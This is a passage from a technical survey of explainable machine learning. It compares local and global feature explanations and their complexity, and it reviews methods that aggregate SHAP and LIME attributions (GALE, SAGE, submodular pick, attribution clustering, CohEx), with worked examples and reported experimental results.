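| Find the smallest global sufficient reason | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
| Check that a feature is in no minimal reason for one input | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Check that a feature is in no minimal reason for any input | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |
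| Check that a feature is necessary for one input | fast | fast | fast |
| Check that a feature is necessary for every input | fast | fast | coNP-complete |

Local explanations of linear models are easier to find than global ones, as is commonly expected. For one input, each feature pushes the score up or down by a known amount. One can fix the features that push hardest towards the actual output until the rest could no longer reverse it. It is harder to tell whether a feature matters globally, because a feature with a nonzero weight may never change the output. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, and a model returns 1 if 10·x1 + 10·x2 + 10·x3 + x4 is at least 20. Then x4 never matters, because the other three always contribute a multiple of 10. If the threshold is 21, x4 decides the output whenever exactly two of the others are 1. So finding out whether x4 matters requires knowing whether some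 of the other weights add up to a particular total, which is a well-known hard problem called subset sum.

For decision trees and neural networks, the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find globally than locally. One can start with all n features and try dropping each once, leaving it out if the rest are still sufficient. The minimal global reason is unique, so every order of dropping features leads to it and n checks are enough. Locally, different orders can lead to different reasons, and finding the shortest may mean searching through exponentially many sets. Each global check is fast for a tree, where one compares pairs of leaves. For a neural network, each global check is coNP-complete, although verification software can attempt it.

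The global set is easy to find partly because it contains little information. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, acknowledge that it often includes nearly every feature, since a feature stays in if it matters for even one input. The ease of finding this set therefore doesn't show that neural networks are easier to understand globally than locally.

### A switch with three features

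A small model with three binary features, x1, x2 and x3, shows what such a set leaves out. The model returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 otherwise. For any input, two features are enough to determine the output. At (1,1,0) the reason is {x1, x2}, because the model returns 1 whenever both are 1, regardless of x3. At (0,1,0) the reason is {x1, x3}.

Every feature is necessary for some inputs. Changing x2 flips the output whenever x1 = 1, changing x3 flips it whenever x1 = 0, and changing x1 flips it whenever x2 and x3 differ. The minimal global sufficient reason is therefore {x1, x2, x3}. This is correct, but it only lists the model's features and doesn't show that x1 selects which of the other two counts. Of the 256 possible models with three yes-or-no features, 218 have this same global set, including a majority vote and a model that checks whether the number of 1s is odd.

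The local reasons contained more than this. With values and outputs attached, four of them describe the whole model:

| If | and | the output is |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | x2 = 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 0 | x3 = 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 0 | x3 = 0 | 0 |

Pooling the features discards their values, so the result no longer shows the switching. Algorithms that merge local rules are designed to keep this information, but their output depends on which rules they receive. When x2 and x3 are both 1, no reason is shorter than {x2, x3}, so a tool might return it. The reader would then get a correct rule that does not involve the switch.

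"Global explanation" has several meanings, which is part of the problem. *Why this and not that?* (2025) contrasts the global set of features with an explanation of the whole classifier, such as the shortest formula that lists its conditions. For the switch, this formula could be "(x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)", which does show that x1 switches between x2 and x3. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* states that its global explanations are sets of features, not rules of this kind. The results about uniqueness and fast computation apply to the sets, a much weaker kind of explanation than most readers would have in mind.

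In larger models, the global set can be very large even when every local reason is short. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) notes that a decision tree with d levels of questions depends on 2ᵈ − 1 features if each question is about a different feature. The switch is the case d = 2. With ten levels, every output has a reason of at most ten features, but the global set has 1,023.

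Short local reasons guarantee some global structure. *Submodular Goal Value of Boolean Functions* (2017) cites a classic result that if every input has a sufficient reason of at most k features, some decision tree reproduces the model exactly and has depth at most quadratic in k. For k = 10 that still allows about a hundred levels, so the tree may be far too large to read. The guarantee does not hold if the reasons are short only on average. Even the average number of questions in the best tree can then be exponentially larger than the average size of a reason.

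### Allowing exceptions

Exact reasons are strict, and the obvious remedy is to accept a set of features that usually determines the output. Bassan and colleagues (2026) define the global value of a feature set S as the probability that the model gives the same output for a randomly drawn input and a second random input that agrees with it on S. If the switch's features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the values are as follows.

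| Features in S | Global value |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1/2 |
| x2, or x3 | 5/8 |
| any two | 3/4 |
| all three | 1 |

A user who accepts a value of 3/4 can choose any two features, so there are three minimal sets instead of one. Bassan and colleagues prove that in general the number of minimal sets can again grow like 2ⁿ/√n.

The global value is still convenient to work with because adding a feature to S never lowers it. Adding a feature can lower the corresponding local value, which holds the first input fixed. For example, the switch returns 1 at (1,1,0), as it does for three quarters of inputs with x2 = 1 but only half of those with x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. Averaged over all inputs, such losses cannot outweigh the gains, because knowing more about an input never makes its output harder to predict on average.

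Because of this monotonicity, dropping features one at a time finds a minimal global set in polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, provided the value is measured on a fixed dataset. The local version of the problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

Finding the smallest set, rather than just one from which no feature can be dropped, requires a further property. When the features are independent, the global value is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the switch, x1 adds nothing by itself, 1/8 once x2 is known, and 1/4 once x2 and x3 are known. For contrastive reasons, the chance of flipping the output by redrawing a set of features is instead submodular, meaning that a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. A greedy method that keeps adding the most useful feature then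 finds a global contrastive reason whose size exceeds the smallest by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The guarantee for global sufficient reasons is weaker. For local reasons, no fast method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

The zero next to x1 illustrates a weakness of greedy methods, which is that a feature that matters only in combination looks useless at the first step. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* tests this weakness on models where one decoy feature helps by itself and several others help only together. In 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features, the greedy method ended with an error (one minus the global value) of 1/4. The paper's own method queries the model to estimate how strongly its output jointly depends on each small group of features, discards features with little influence, and searches the remaining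 sets exhaustively. It found the right set in all 40 runs. With high probability, it comes within a chosen margin of the best set of k features. Its running time grows polynomially with the total number of features but exponentially with k.

The difference was much smaller on neural networks trained on nine real tabular datasets. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy one in 211, but the greedy choice was never more than 0.018 worse than the best. Even the best sets could still leave the prediction uncertain. For a network that classifies finished games of noughts and crosses, the three most informative squares were the centre and two corners, but two random boards that agreed on these squares still got different predictions 33% of the time. The method also draws each feature independently, so many of its boards could not occur in a real game.

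### Models that SHAP recovers completely

SHAP values combine well when the model is additive, meaning a sum of one-feature functions, because each feature's SHAP value is then the value of that feature's function, up to a constant. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* proves that this holds for the usual version of SHAP even if the features are correlated.

Collecting explanations therefore traces out the functions. In the example with ten features between 0 and 1, suppose that each function hardly changes when its feature moves by 0.1. An explanation at the input where every feature is 0.1 gives the value of each function at 0.1. Four more explanations, with every feature at 0.3, then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, give the values at those points. We can then predict the output in any of the 9,765,625 boxes by adding the ten matching values to the model's average output. Five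 explanations are enough because each feature's contribution does not depend on the other features.

The paper also tests the result on an additive model trained on the Folktables Travel dataset. The values that standard SHAP software computed for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's curve in the model.

A full set of SHAP values can show whether a model is additive. If each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's own value, the model must be additive, because the SHAP values add up to its output. Otherwise the model has interactions between features, and an explanation needs separate terms for them. Explanations with terms for groups of up to n features recover every model whose interactions involve at most n features. But with ten features, a complete explanation of one output has 1,023 terms, and the larger interactions are hard to estimate. In a test with artificial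 models, an interaction among three features could be measured precisely, while one among seven could be detected but would have taken too many samples to measure.

How often this good case arises depends on the data. In a comparison on four datasets, additive models were fairly accurate, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The amount of interaction varied greatly between types of model and did not correspond to accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example, had a lot of interaction but were often less accurate than additive models.

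Correlated features can cause a further problem for non-additive models. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model whose real inputs all lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every input on the ring, but the output still depends on it. This happens because the SHAP values also depend on the model's outputs off the ring, which cancel the effect. So even the local explanations for every real input are not enough to tell whether the model uses a feature. The paper proves that a feature is irrelevant if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features can take separately. Shuffling each column of the dataset separately before computing the explanations gives a sample of these combinations.

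### How many inputs it takes to check the explanations

The explanations so far have been correct, but a company that explains its own decisions may have reasons to provide misleading ones. Users might hope to detect this by pooling their explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many explanations they would need. In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the model there. An explanation is bad if the classifier and the model disagree on more than a chosen share of the inputs in the region. An auditor receives a random sample of inputs with their outputs and explanations, and has to estimate what share of explanations is bad without querying the model further.

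The answer depends mainly on λ, the probability that a random input falls into the smallest of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditing method fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations, unless its sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also describe a method that succeeds with a sample of about that size, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required. For uniform data and the boxes above, λ is at most 0.2¹⁰, so an auditor would need at least 9,765,625 random inputs to expect one in a given box.

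Pooling weak evidence from many regions does not avoid this either, even though a few regions will contain two or three inputs by chance. The proof constructs models for which a handful of inputs per region gives no information about how many explanations are bad.

An accurate local explanation can sometimes cover only a small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii and give the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear classifier is used to explain the label of any point on the outer sphere inside a ball, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 10 that is about one input in 20,000, and for d = 100 it is less than one in 10⁴⁷. The model can still be explained globally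 in one sentence, by saying that the label depends on the distance from the centre. The local explanations are more complicated than the global one because they use straight boundaries to describe round ones.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same difficulty with images, where a map of the important pixels in one picture would be of little use for almost any other. They are more hopeful about anchors for tabular data with few features, since the anchor method looks for large regions. Their framework does not cover SHAP because a SHAP explanation does not specify a region in which it should hold.

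The lower bound also applies only to auditors who cannot choose their inputs. An auditor who can query the model and draw realistic inputs from a chosen region can test an explanation directly. By a standard bound, about 740 inputs are enough to estimate the explanation's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region. This is why Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

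If the auditor can already trust the explanations, they can help audit the model itself with fewer queries. *XAudit* (2022) finds that the reduction varies widely between types of explanation and is often small in the worst case, but every type tested in its experiments significantly reduced the average number of queries.

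## Tests of averaging attributions over a dataset

The SHAP values of an additive model trace out its functions exactly, but analysts seldom check whether their model is additive. Most simply compute SHAP values for a sample of inputs and average the absolute values. If φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for input i, the importance of feature j over m inputs is

Iⱼ = (1/m) · Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|.

The analyst then ranks the features by this number, usually in a bar chart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite ten scientific papers from 2022 to 2024 that use SHAP for global importance, and add that researchers often discard the features at the bottom of the ranking.

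### What the average leaves out

Suppose feature A has a SHAP value of 3.0 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest, while feature B has a value of 0.1 for half of the inputs and −0.1 for the other half. Which feature ranks higher depends on how the values are summarized across the dataset.

| Summary of the SHAP values | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.089 | 0.01 |
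| Largest absolute value | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(SHAP values usually average about zero over the background population, so a real feature like A would have a value of about −0.03 for the other 99% of inputs. Its mean absolute value would then be 0.06, which is still below B's.)

According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the software ranks features by mean absolute value by default, but sorting by the maximum is better for finding strong effects on individual people. With the maximum, though, a single odd input can put a feature at the top. *InstaSHAP* uses the variance, which gives large values more weight without depending on one input.

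Rare strong effects do occur in real models. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on 79 features of 14,407 Americans to predict their risk of death over about twenty years. Many medical test results had low average importance but strongly affected the prediction for a few people. These rare, large effects always raised the predicted risk. A bar chart of averages cannot show this, so Lundberg and colleagues also drew a beeswarm plot, which has one dot per person for each feature.

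Taking the absolute value also removes an attribution's sign. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) tries averaging the attributions before taking the absolute value, which lowers the scores of features that push some outputs up and others down. This method does not work for SHAP values if the features are independent and the explained inputs represent the background population, because every feature's attributions then average zero.

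Some important features have no overall direction to report. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model that adds a squared feature to a linear one. One such model is X1² − 1 + X2/2, where X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.97 for X1 and 0.40 for X2. Yet the best straight-line fit to the model gives X1 a slope of zero, because raising X1 lowers the output when X1 is negative and raises it when X1 is positive. Kim and colleagues propose printing the slopes beside the SHAP ranking, along with the share of the model's variance that the straight-line fit reproduces. In this example that share is only 11%, which is too low for readers to rely on the slopes.

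Averaging also hides interactions, which is why the product and the average of x1 and x2 had identical scores. It hides subgroups too. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) simulated a dataset in which one class consisted of two subgroups that belonged to it for different reasons. The SHAP values formed two clusters that matched the subgroups, but a single average would have merged them. The bar plot in the SHAP software can draw separate bars for each group of inputs if the analyst knows which groups to compare.

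Even separate averages can mislead, because the SHAP values for one group of inputs also depend on how the model behaves on other inputs. *Regional Explanations* describes a model that uses X1 and X2 when X6 is negative, and X3 and X4 when X6 is positive. Suppose that the features are independent and X6 is equally likely to be negative or positive. When X6 is negative, X3 has no effect, but it still receives a quarter of the credit it would have in a model that always used it. When X6 is positive, X3 receives three quarters of that credit. An analyst who averaged over the inputs with negative X6 would therefore wrongly conclude that X3 mattered there, with a third of the importance it has in the other group.

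### GALE, an early test on text

Van der Linden and colleagues tested how well averages of this kind represent a model's global behaviour. They called their approach GALE (Global Aggregations of Local Explanations) and applied it to LIME's attributions for words. Write Wᵢⱼ for the attribution of word j in document i. The LIME paper scores each word by its global LIME importance, which it uses to select examples for users to read:

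I_LIME(j) = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| ).

This formula assumes that words with larger attributions have larger effects, even when the attributions come from different documents. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the size of an attribution also depends on how many words the credit is divided among and on the output that the explanation has to reproduce. The formula also assumes that words which occur more often matter more.

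Their first alternative, average importance, drops the assumption about frequency. It divides by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero attribution:

I_avg(j) = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / nⱼ.

However, averaging assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. The word "hockey" may be decisive in classifying a post as belonging to a hockey newsgroup but have little effect in a post about medicine, and the medical posts then lower its average attribution.

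Homogeneity-weighted importance instead favours words whose influence is concentrated in a few classes. It first computes the share of word j's importance that falls in each class c:

p(c, j) = √( Σ over documents i in c of |Wᵢⱼ| ) / Σ over all classes of the same square root.

The entropy of these shares, Hⱼ = −Σ_c p(c, j) · log p(c, j), is zero if one class has all the importance, and is highest if every class has an equal share. The final score is

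I_H(j) = [ 1 − (Hⱼ − H_min)/(H_max − H_min) ] · I_LIME(j),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. This score no longer requires a word to have the same effect everywhere, and it penalises common words that are spread across classes. But it assumes that an important word points to particular classes, and, like the average, it still compares attributions from different documents.

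Suppose the word "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 900 documents spread evenly over the classes, and "hockey" has an attribution of 0.4 in each of ten documents that are all in one class.

| Score | "the" | "hockey" |
|---|---|---|
| Global LIME importance | 3 | 2 |
| Average importance | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Homogeneity-weighted importance | 0 | 2 |

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the three scores on two tasks. In the first, sentiment analysis, a recurrent neural network classified 3,000 sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. In the second, a convolutional network assigned about 20,000 newsgroup posts to 20 topics with about 75% accuracy.

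To measure how well a ranking captured the words that mattered, they deleted words from each test document in the order of the global ranking. After each deletion they recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class had fallen. The measure for K deletions is

AOPC_global = 1/(K + 1) · average over documents of Σ from k = 0 to K of [ f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ) ],

where xᵏ is the document without its k highest-ranked words and f gives the probability of the original prediction. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.7 and then 0.4, the score for K = 2 is (0 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.23. A good ranking produces large drops early on. They deleted up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post, and compared the results with deleting words at random.

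Global LIME importance did only slightly better than random deletion on both tasks, and no better for the first few words. The two alternatives produced higher scores and much steeper initial drops. Average importance was slightly ahead on sentiment, while homogeneity-weighted importance was ahead by more on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the better method differs between the tasks because an attribution in a two-class task carries information about both classes, whereas in a 20-class task it concerns only the predicted one.

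All three scores used the same LIME explanations, so the explanations contained global information that LIME's own formula did not capture. However, part of the measured drop may come from how the network handles broken text, because a sentence without most of its words is unlike anything in the training data. Random deletion may not fully control for this, since it removes the same number of words but does not necessarily leave equally strange sentences.

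Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, repeated the comparison with anchors instead of LIME. They used newer language models, including DeBERTa, to classify tweets by sentiment and Amazon reviews as spam or genuine. This time average importance did worst. LIME's square-root formula and the homogeneity-weighted score did about as well as their own new formula, which estimates how likely each word is to appear as an anchor while allowing for anchors that arise by chance.

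A change in the measure probably explains much of the reversal. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 top-ranked words for each class, which left documents without those words unchanged. A word that occurs only once, as an anchor, gets the highest possible average, but deleting it affects only one document. Their ranking by average picked out rare words such as "kumar" and "castle", while the square-root formula still favoured words like "the" and "it". The finding that the choice of aggregation matters has therefore held up, but no formula has proved best in general.

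Mor and colleagues also tested adding words instead of deleting them. They appended the sentence "It is just a small item" to toy reviews labeled as spam, because "small" was among the top ten words for genuine reviews. The classifier's accuracy fell by 60%, compared with 8% when they replaced "small" with "usual". They wrote eight such trials by hand, and in all of them the top-ranked word lowered accuracy far more than replacing or omitting it did. So aggregated local explanations can identify words that influence a model across many documents.

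### Dependence plots and interaction values

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced two tools that keep more of the information in SHAP values. One is the dependence plot, which shows a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values, with one dot per input. It restores the sign and shape of the effect, such as the U shape of X1² above. In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, the dots for the many people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 lay at different heights. Colouring the dots by age showed that this was because the model treated high blood pressure as more dangerous in younger people.

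One can draw a curve through each plot and add up the curves to form a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) compared curves derived in this way from SHAP values with curves fitted directly to a neural network's outputs. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in reproducing those outputs.

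| Dataset | Curves from SHAP values | Curves fitted directly (splines) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | 4.83 | 1.71 |
| Magic (a standard benchmark) | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Consumer credit | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The fitted curves were better on every dataset, though only the loan data showed a very large gap. When features are independent, averaging the SHAP values at each feature value gives the best possible additive surrogate, so the gap probably comes from correlated features and estimation error. Neither set of curves can reproduce interactions between features.

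SHAP interaction values separate these out. For a model with two features, the interaction at an input is

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

which is the effect of revealing both features minus the effects of revealing each alone. With more features, the method averages this difference over the sets of other features that one could already have revealed. The result for each input is a table with every feature's separate effect on the diagonal and the interactions elsewhere. Averaging the absolute interactions gives 1 for x1·x2 and 0 for the average of x1 and x2, so this summary does tell the two models apart.

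In the mortality model, interaction values showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was greatest at age 60. The ordinary SHAP values obscured this, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

Measuring interactions between features produces many results. The 79 features in the mortality data form 3,081 pairs. Lundberg and colleagues also studied a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, which form 55,278 pairs, and a hospital dataset with 2,185 features, which form nearly 2.4 million. They estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary SHAP values for the kidney data, and more than three years for the interaction values. Their own algorithm for tree-based models removes most of this computing time, and *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends fast computation to interactions of any size. However,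 someone still has to read the results, and the mortality data have 79,079 groups of three features. *Beyond TreeSHAP* calls for user studies to check whether such explanations improve understanding.

### Importance measured by accuracy

Other methods compute a global score from the start. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the inputs and measures how much the model's error grows. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley formula to accuracy instead of the model's output. Its v(S) is how much lower the average error is when the model has the features in S than when it always predicts the average output.

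These scores measure how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, while SHAP values measure how much it moves the output. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) reports both for this reason. Suppose the true outcome is x1, but a badly trained model returns x1 + x2, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. With squared error, the scores are as follows.

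| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |

The SHAP ranking correctly shows that the model relies equally on both features. SAGE gives x2 a negative score because using it makes the predictions worse. Permutation importance gives x2 a score of zero because its shuffled values worsen the predictions exactly as much as its original values do.

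SAGE values can also be obtained exactly by averaging local explanations, namely the SHAP values for the model's error on each input. But Covert and colleagues found that this took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many model evaluations as estimating SAGE directly. The local values can still be useful. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the hospital data. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but a plot over time of the error attributed to one of the rooms showed when it began.

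To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and checked whether the sum of the included features' scores predicted each model's performance. On three tabular datasets the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99, and permutation importance did almost equally well. On images of handwritten digits the correlation was only 0.49 for both methods. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP values, so it does not show whether these global methods are better than averaging local attributions. Both global methods also use unrealistic inputs, because shuffling and the sampling that SAGE uses in practice break the links between correlated features.

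Global scores can also disagree with one another even when they contain no errors. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is Z·W plus noise, and a third feature, Q, is correlated with Z but is not part of the formula. All the features follow standard normal distributions, and Z and W are independent. If the correlation between Q and Z is 0.8, different definitions of importance give different answers, even with perfect knowledge of the data.

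| Reduction in squared error from a feature | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added to the other two | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged over all orders (Shapley) | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Q gets credit in the last row because it helps when W is known and Z is not, although it adds nothing once both are known. This is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using global Shapley scores to select features.

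### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A feature can matter even if its average SHAP value is zero, as the ring example showed. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if one first shuffles each column of the data, a small average guarantees that removing the feature changes the output only slightly. The guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values, even if its estimates are inaccurate.

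Rankings by mean absolute SHAP value also tend to agree with rankings from other methods. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) splits a model into separate effects and interactions, and ranks features by the size of their contributions. Across five datasets, its rankings had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with rankings from three versions of SHAP. As the paper acknowledges, this agreement does not show that either ranking is accurate.

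Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran a more direct test in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* by intervening inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and computed SHAP values for it. Then they switched off individual features in the language model and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. For each of 100 sentences, they compared these changes with the SHAP values for that sentence and with SHAP values averaged over the dataset.

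| Correlation with the measured change | Linear probe: this sentence | Linear probe: average | Neural probe: this sentence | Neural probe: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all candidate features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The averages look much worse in the first row because they give high scores to features that are inactive in the sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features, the averages ranked the size of the effects about as well as the sentence's own SHAP values when the probe was linear, and better when it was neural. But they tended to get the direction of the effects wrong. The sentence's own values did better on direction, though their correlations were also weak. Some of the mismatch may come from the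 probes, since the SHAP values explain a probe's output and the interventions measure the language model's output.

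## Tests of methods that select, cluster or merge local explanations

Some methods try to keep more information than averaging attributions does. They choose a few explanations to show in full, group similar ones, merge rules, or keep a few of the simple models behind the explanations.

An obvious alternative to these methods is to train one simple surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce the black box's outputs on a whole dataset. Anyone who can query the black box can do this. If this surrogate describes the model just as well, the local explanations have added nothing to the global understanding of it.

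### Choosing which explanations to read

Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed together with LIME, chooses a fixed number of explanations for a person with limited time. It starts from a table W of absolute attributions, with a row for each input i and a column for each feature j. Each feature gets its global LIME importance Iⱼ, the square root of its column's total. The score of a set V of inputs is

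c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over all features j with a nonzero attribution for at least one input in V.

Ribeiro and colleagues call this score coverage, although it counts features rather than measuring the share of inputs that an explanation applies to. Finding the set with the highest score is NP-hard, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the input that raises the score most. Because the score is submodular, this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

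Suppose LIME has explained a model's ratings of four film reviews, with these invented attributions in percentage points.

| Review | "not" | "bad" | "superb" | "plot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Importance Iⱼ | √9 = 3 | √4 = 2 | √4 = 2 | √1 = 1 |

On their own, reviews 1 to 4 score 5, 3, 4 and 2, so the algorithm picks review 1 first. Review 2 would then add nothing, review 3 would add 1 and review 4 would add 2. With a budget of two, the reader sees reviews 1 and 4, which together score 7 out of a possible 8.

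The reader sees "not" raise a rating but is not shown that it lowers the rating of review 2. The algorithm treats review 2 as redundant because W contains no signs, although this is the review most likely to correct a false impression. The problem is worse for the product x1·x2. All its SHAP values have the same size, so any one explanation gets the full score and the other three add nothing to it.

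Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations chosen by submodular pick help someone identify the better of two models. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. These features correlated with the rating in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. A simulated user distrusted any artificial features that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on them. Across 800 runs, submodular pick led the user to the better forest more often than random selection, especially when the user saw only a few explanations.

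Submodular pick also helped people recruited online choose between two text classifiers. One had 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts but only 57.3% on new websites, while the other had 88.6% and 69.0%. After reading explanations of six documents, people identified the second classifier as the better one more often when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were selected at random.

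A person can succeed at this task by noticing one absurd feature, so these results do not show that anyone could describe how either classifier works. The simulated test included explanations taken from a single approximation of the whole classifier, and they were only slightly better than random ones. But that approximation was not a readable surrogate such as a small tree, which would have been the obvious alternative to test.

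### Clustering attributions

A reader of a few selected explanations also does not know how many inputs each one represents. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with a method called Global Attribution Mapping.

1. Take the absolute values of each input's attributions and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
2. Compute a distance between every two attributions that depends on how differently they rank the features.
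3. Pick K attributions at random as centres and assign every other attribution to the nearest one.
4. Replace each centre with the member of its cluster that has the smallest total distance to the others, reassign the attributions, and repeat.
5. Report the K centres and the size of each cluster.

One of the two distances is the sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over all pairs of features that the two attributions rank in opposite orders. Here wᵢ is the product of feature i's two weights, one from each attribution. For the attributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the distance is 0.18 × 0.08 = 0.0144. The distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is zero, because both rank the first feature higher.

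Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two groups of inputs. Only feature A predicted the label in one group, and only feature B in the other. They trained a small neural network on the data and explained 2,000 of its outputs with LIME. When the groups were equal in size, the method found a cluster of 953 inputs in which A had a weight of 0.93, and another of 1,047 in which B had a weight of 0.95. When A was the predictive feature for 75% of inputs, the clusters contained 72% and 28% of the inputs. Averaging the explanations across the two equal groups would have shown only that A and B mattered about equally.

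Poor attributions produce poor clusters, though. With Integrated Gradients, the clusters contained 610 and 1,390 inputs, although the true groups were equal in size. With DeepLIFT, another method that compares each input with a reference input, the cluster sizes and the weights varied greatly with the choice of reference.

On a dataset of mushrooms, the method produced three clusters with almost the same leading features, starting with odour. Ibrahim and colleagues compared these with the feature importances of a separately trained tree model and found that five of its top six features matched. This is weak evidence about the network because, as they acknowledge, two equally accurate models can learn different things. They did not train a surrogate on the network's outputs. In one of their user studies, 55 people looked at a bar chart of importances and removed the three least important features.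 They picked the three noise features 94% of the time, but this mainly shows that they could read the chart. When 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared the method with submodular pick, about a third preferred the method, a third preferred submodular pick and a third had no preference.

Like submodular pick, the method discards signs. It would therefore give x1·x2 and the average of x1 and x2 the same summary, a single cluster with weights (0.5, 0.5).

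### Cohorts and regions

An analyst can also average attributions separately for groups that are already meaningful, as *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) does for football data. However, the model's behaviour outside a group still affects that group's SHAP values.

CohEx, a method by Meng and colleagues, removes this influence by recomputing the explanations. It first divides the data into cohorts by placing random centres in the input space and assigning each input to the nearest one. It then recomputes each input's attributions using only inputs from its own cohort as the background, averages the attributions in each cohort, and moves the boundaries to make the attributions within each cohort more alike. Moving the boundaries changes the background, so the method recomputes the attributions and repeats the process until the result stops improving.

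A cohort with x1 = 1 shows why this helps. Within it, the model x1·x2 returns x2, so x2 gets attributions of 1 or −1 and x1 gets 0. For the average of x1 and x2, x2 gets attributions of 1/2 or −1/2 in the same cohort. The recomputed values distinguish the two models, which the overall averages could not.

Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, using four cohorts and SHAP values. They measured how much attributions varied within cohorts, and how much a cohort's explanation changed when they replaced the model's outputs for data outside that cohort with random values. They also measured how closely repeated runs agreed on the cohorts, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

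| Method | Variation within cohorts | Influence from outside | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
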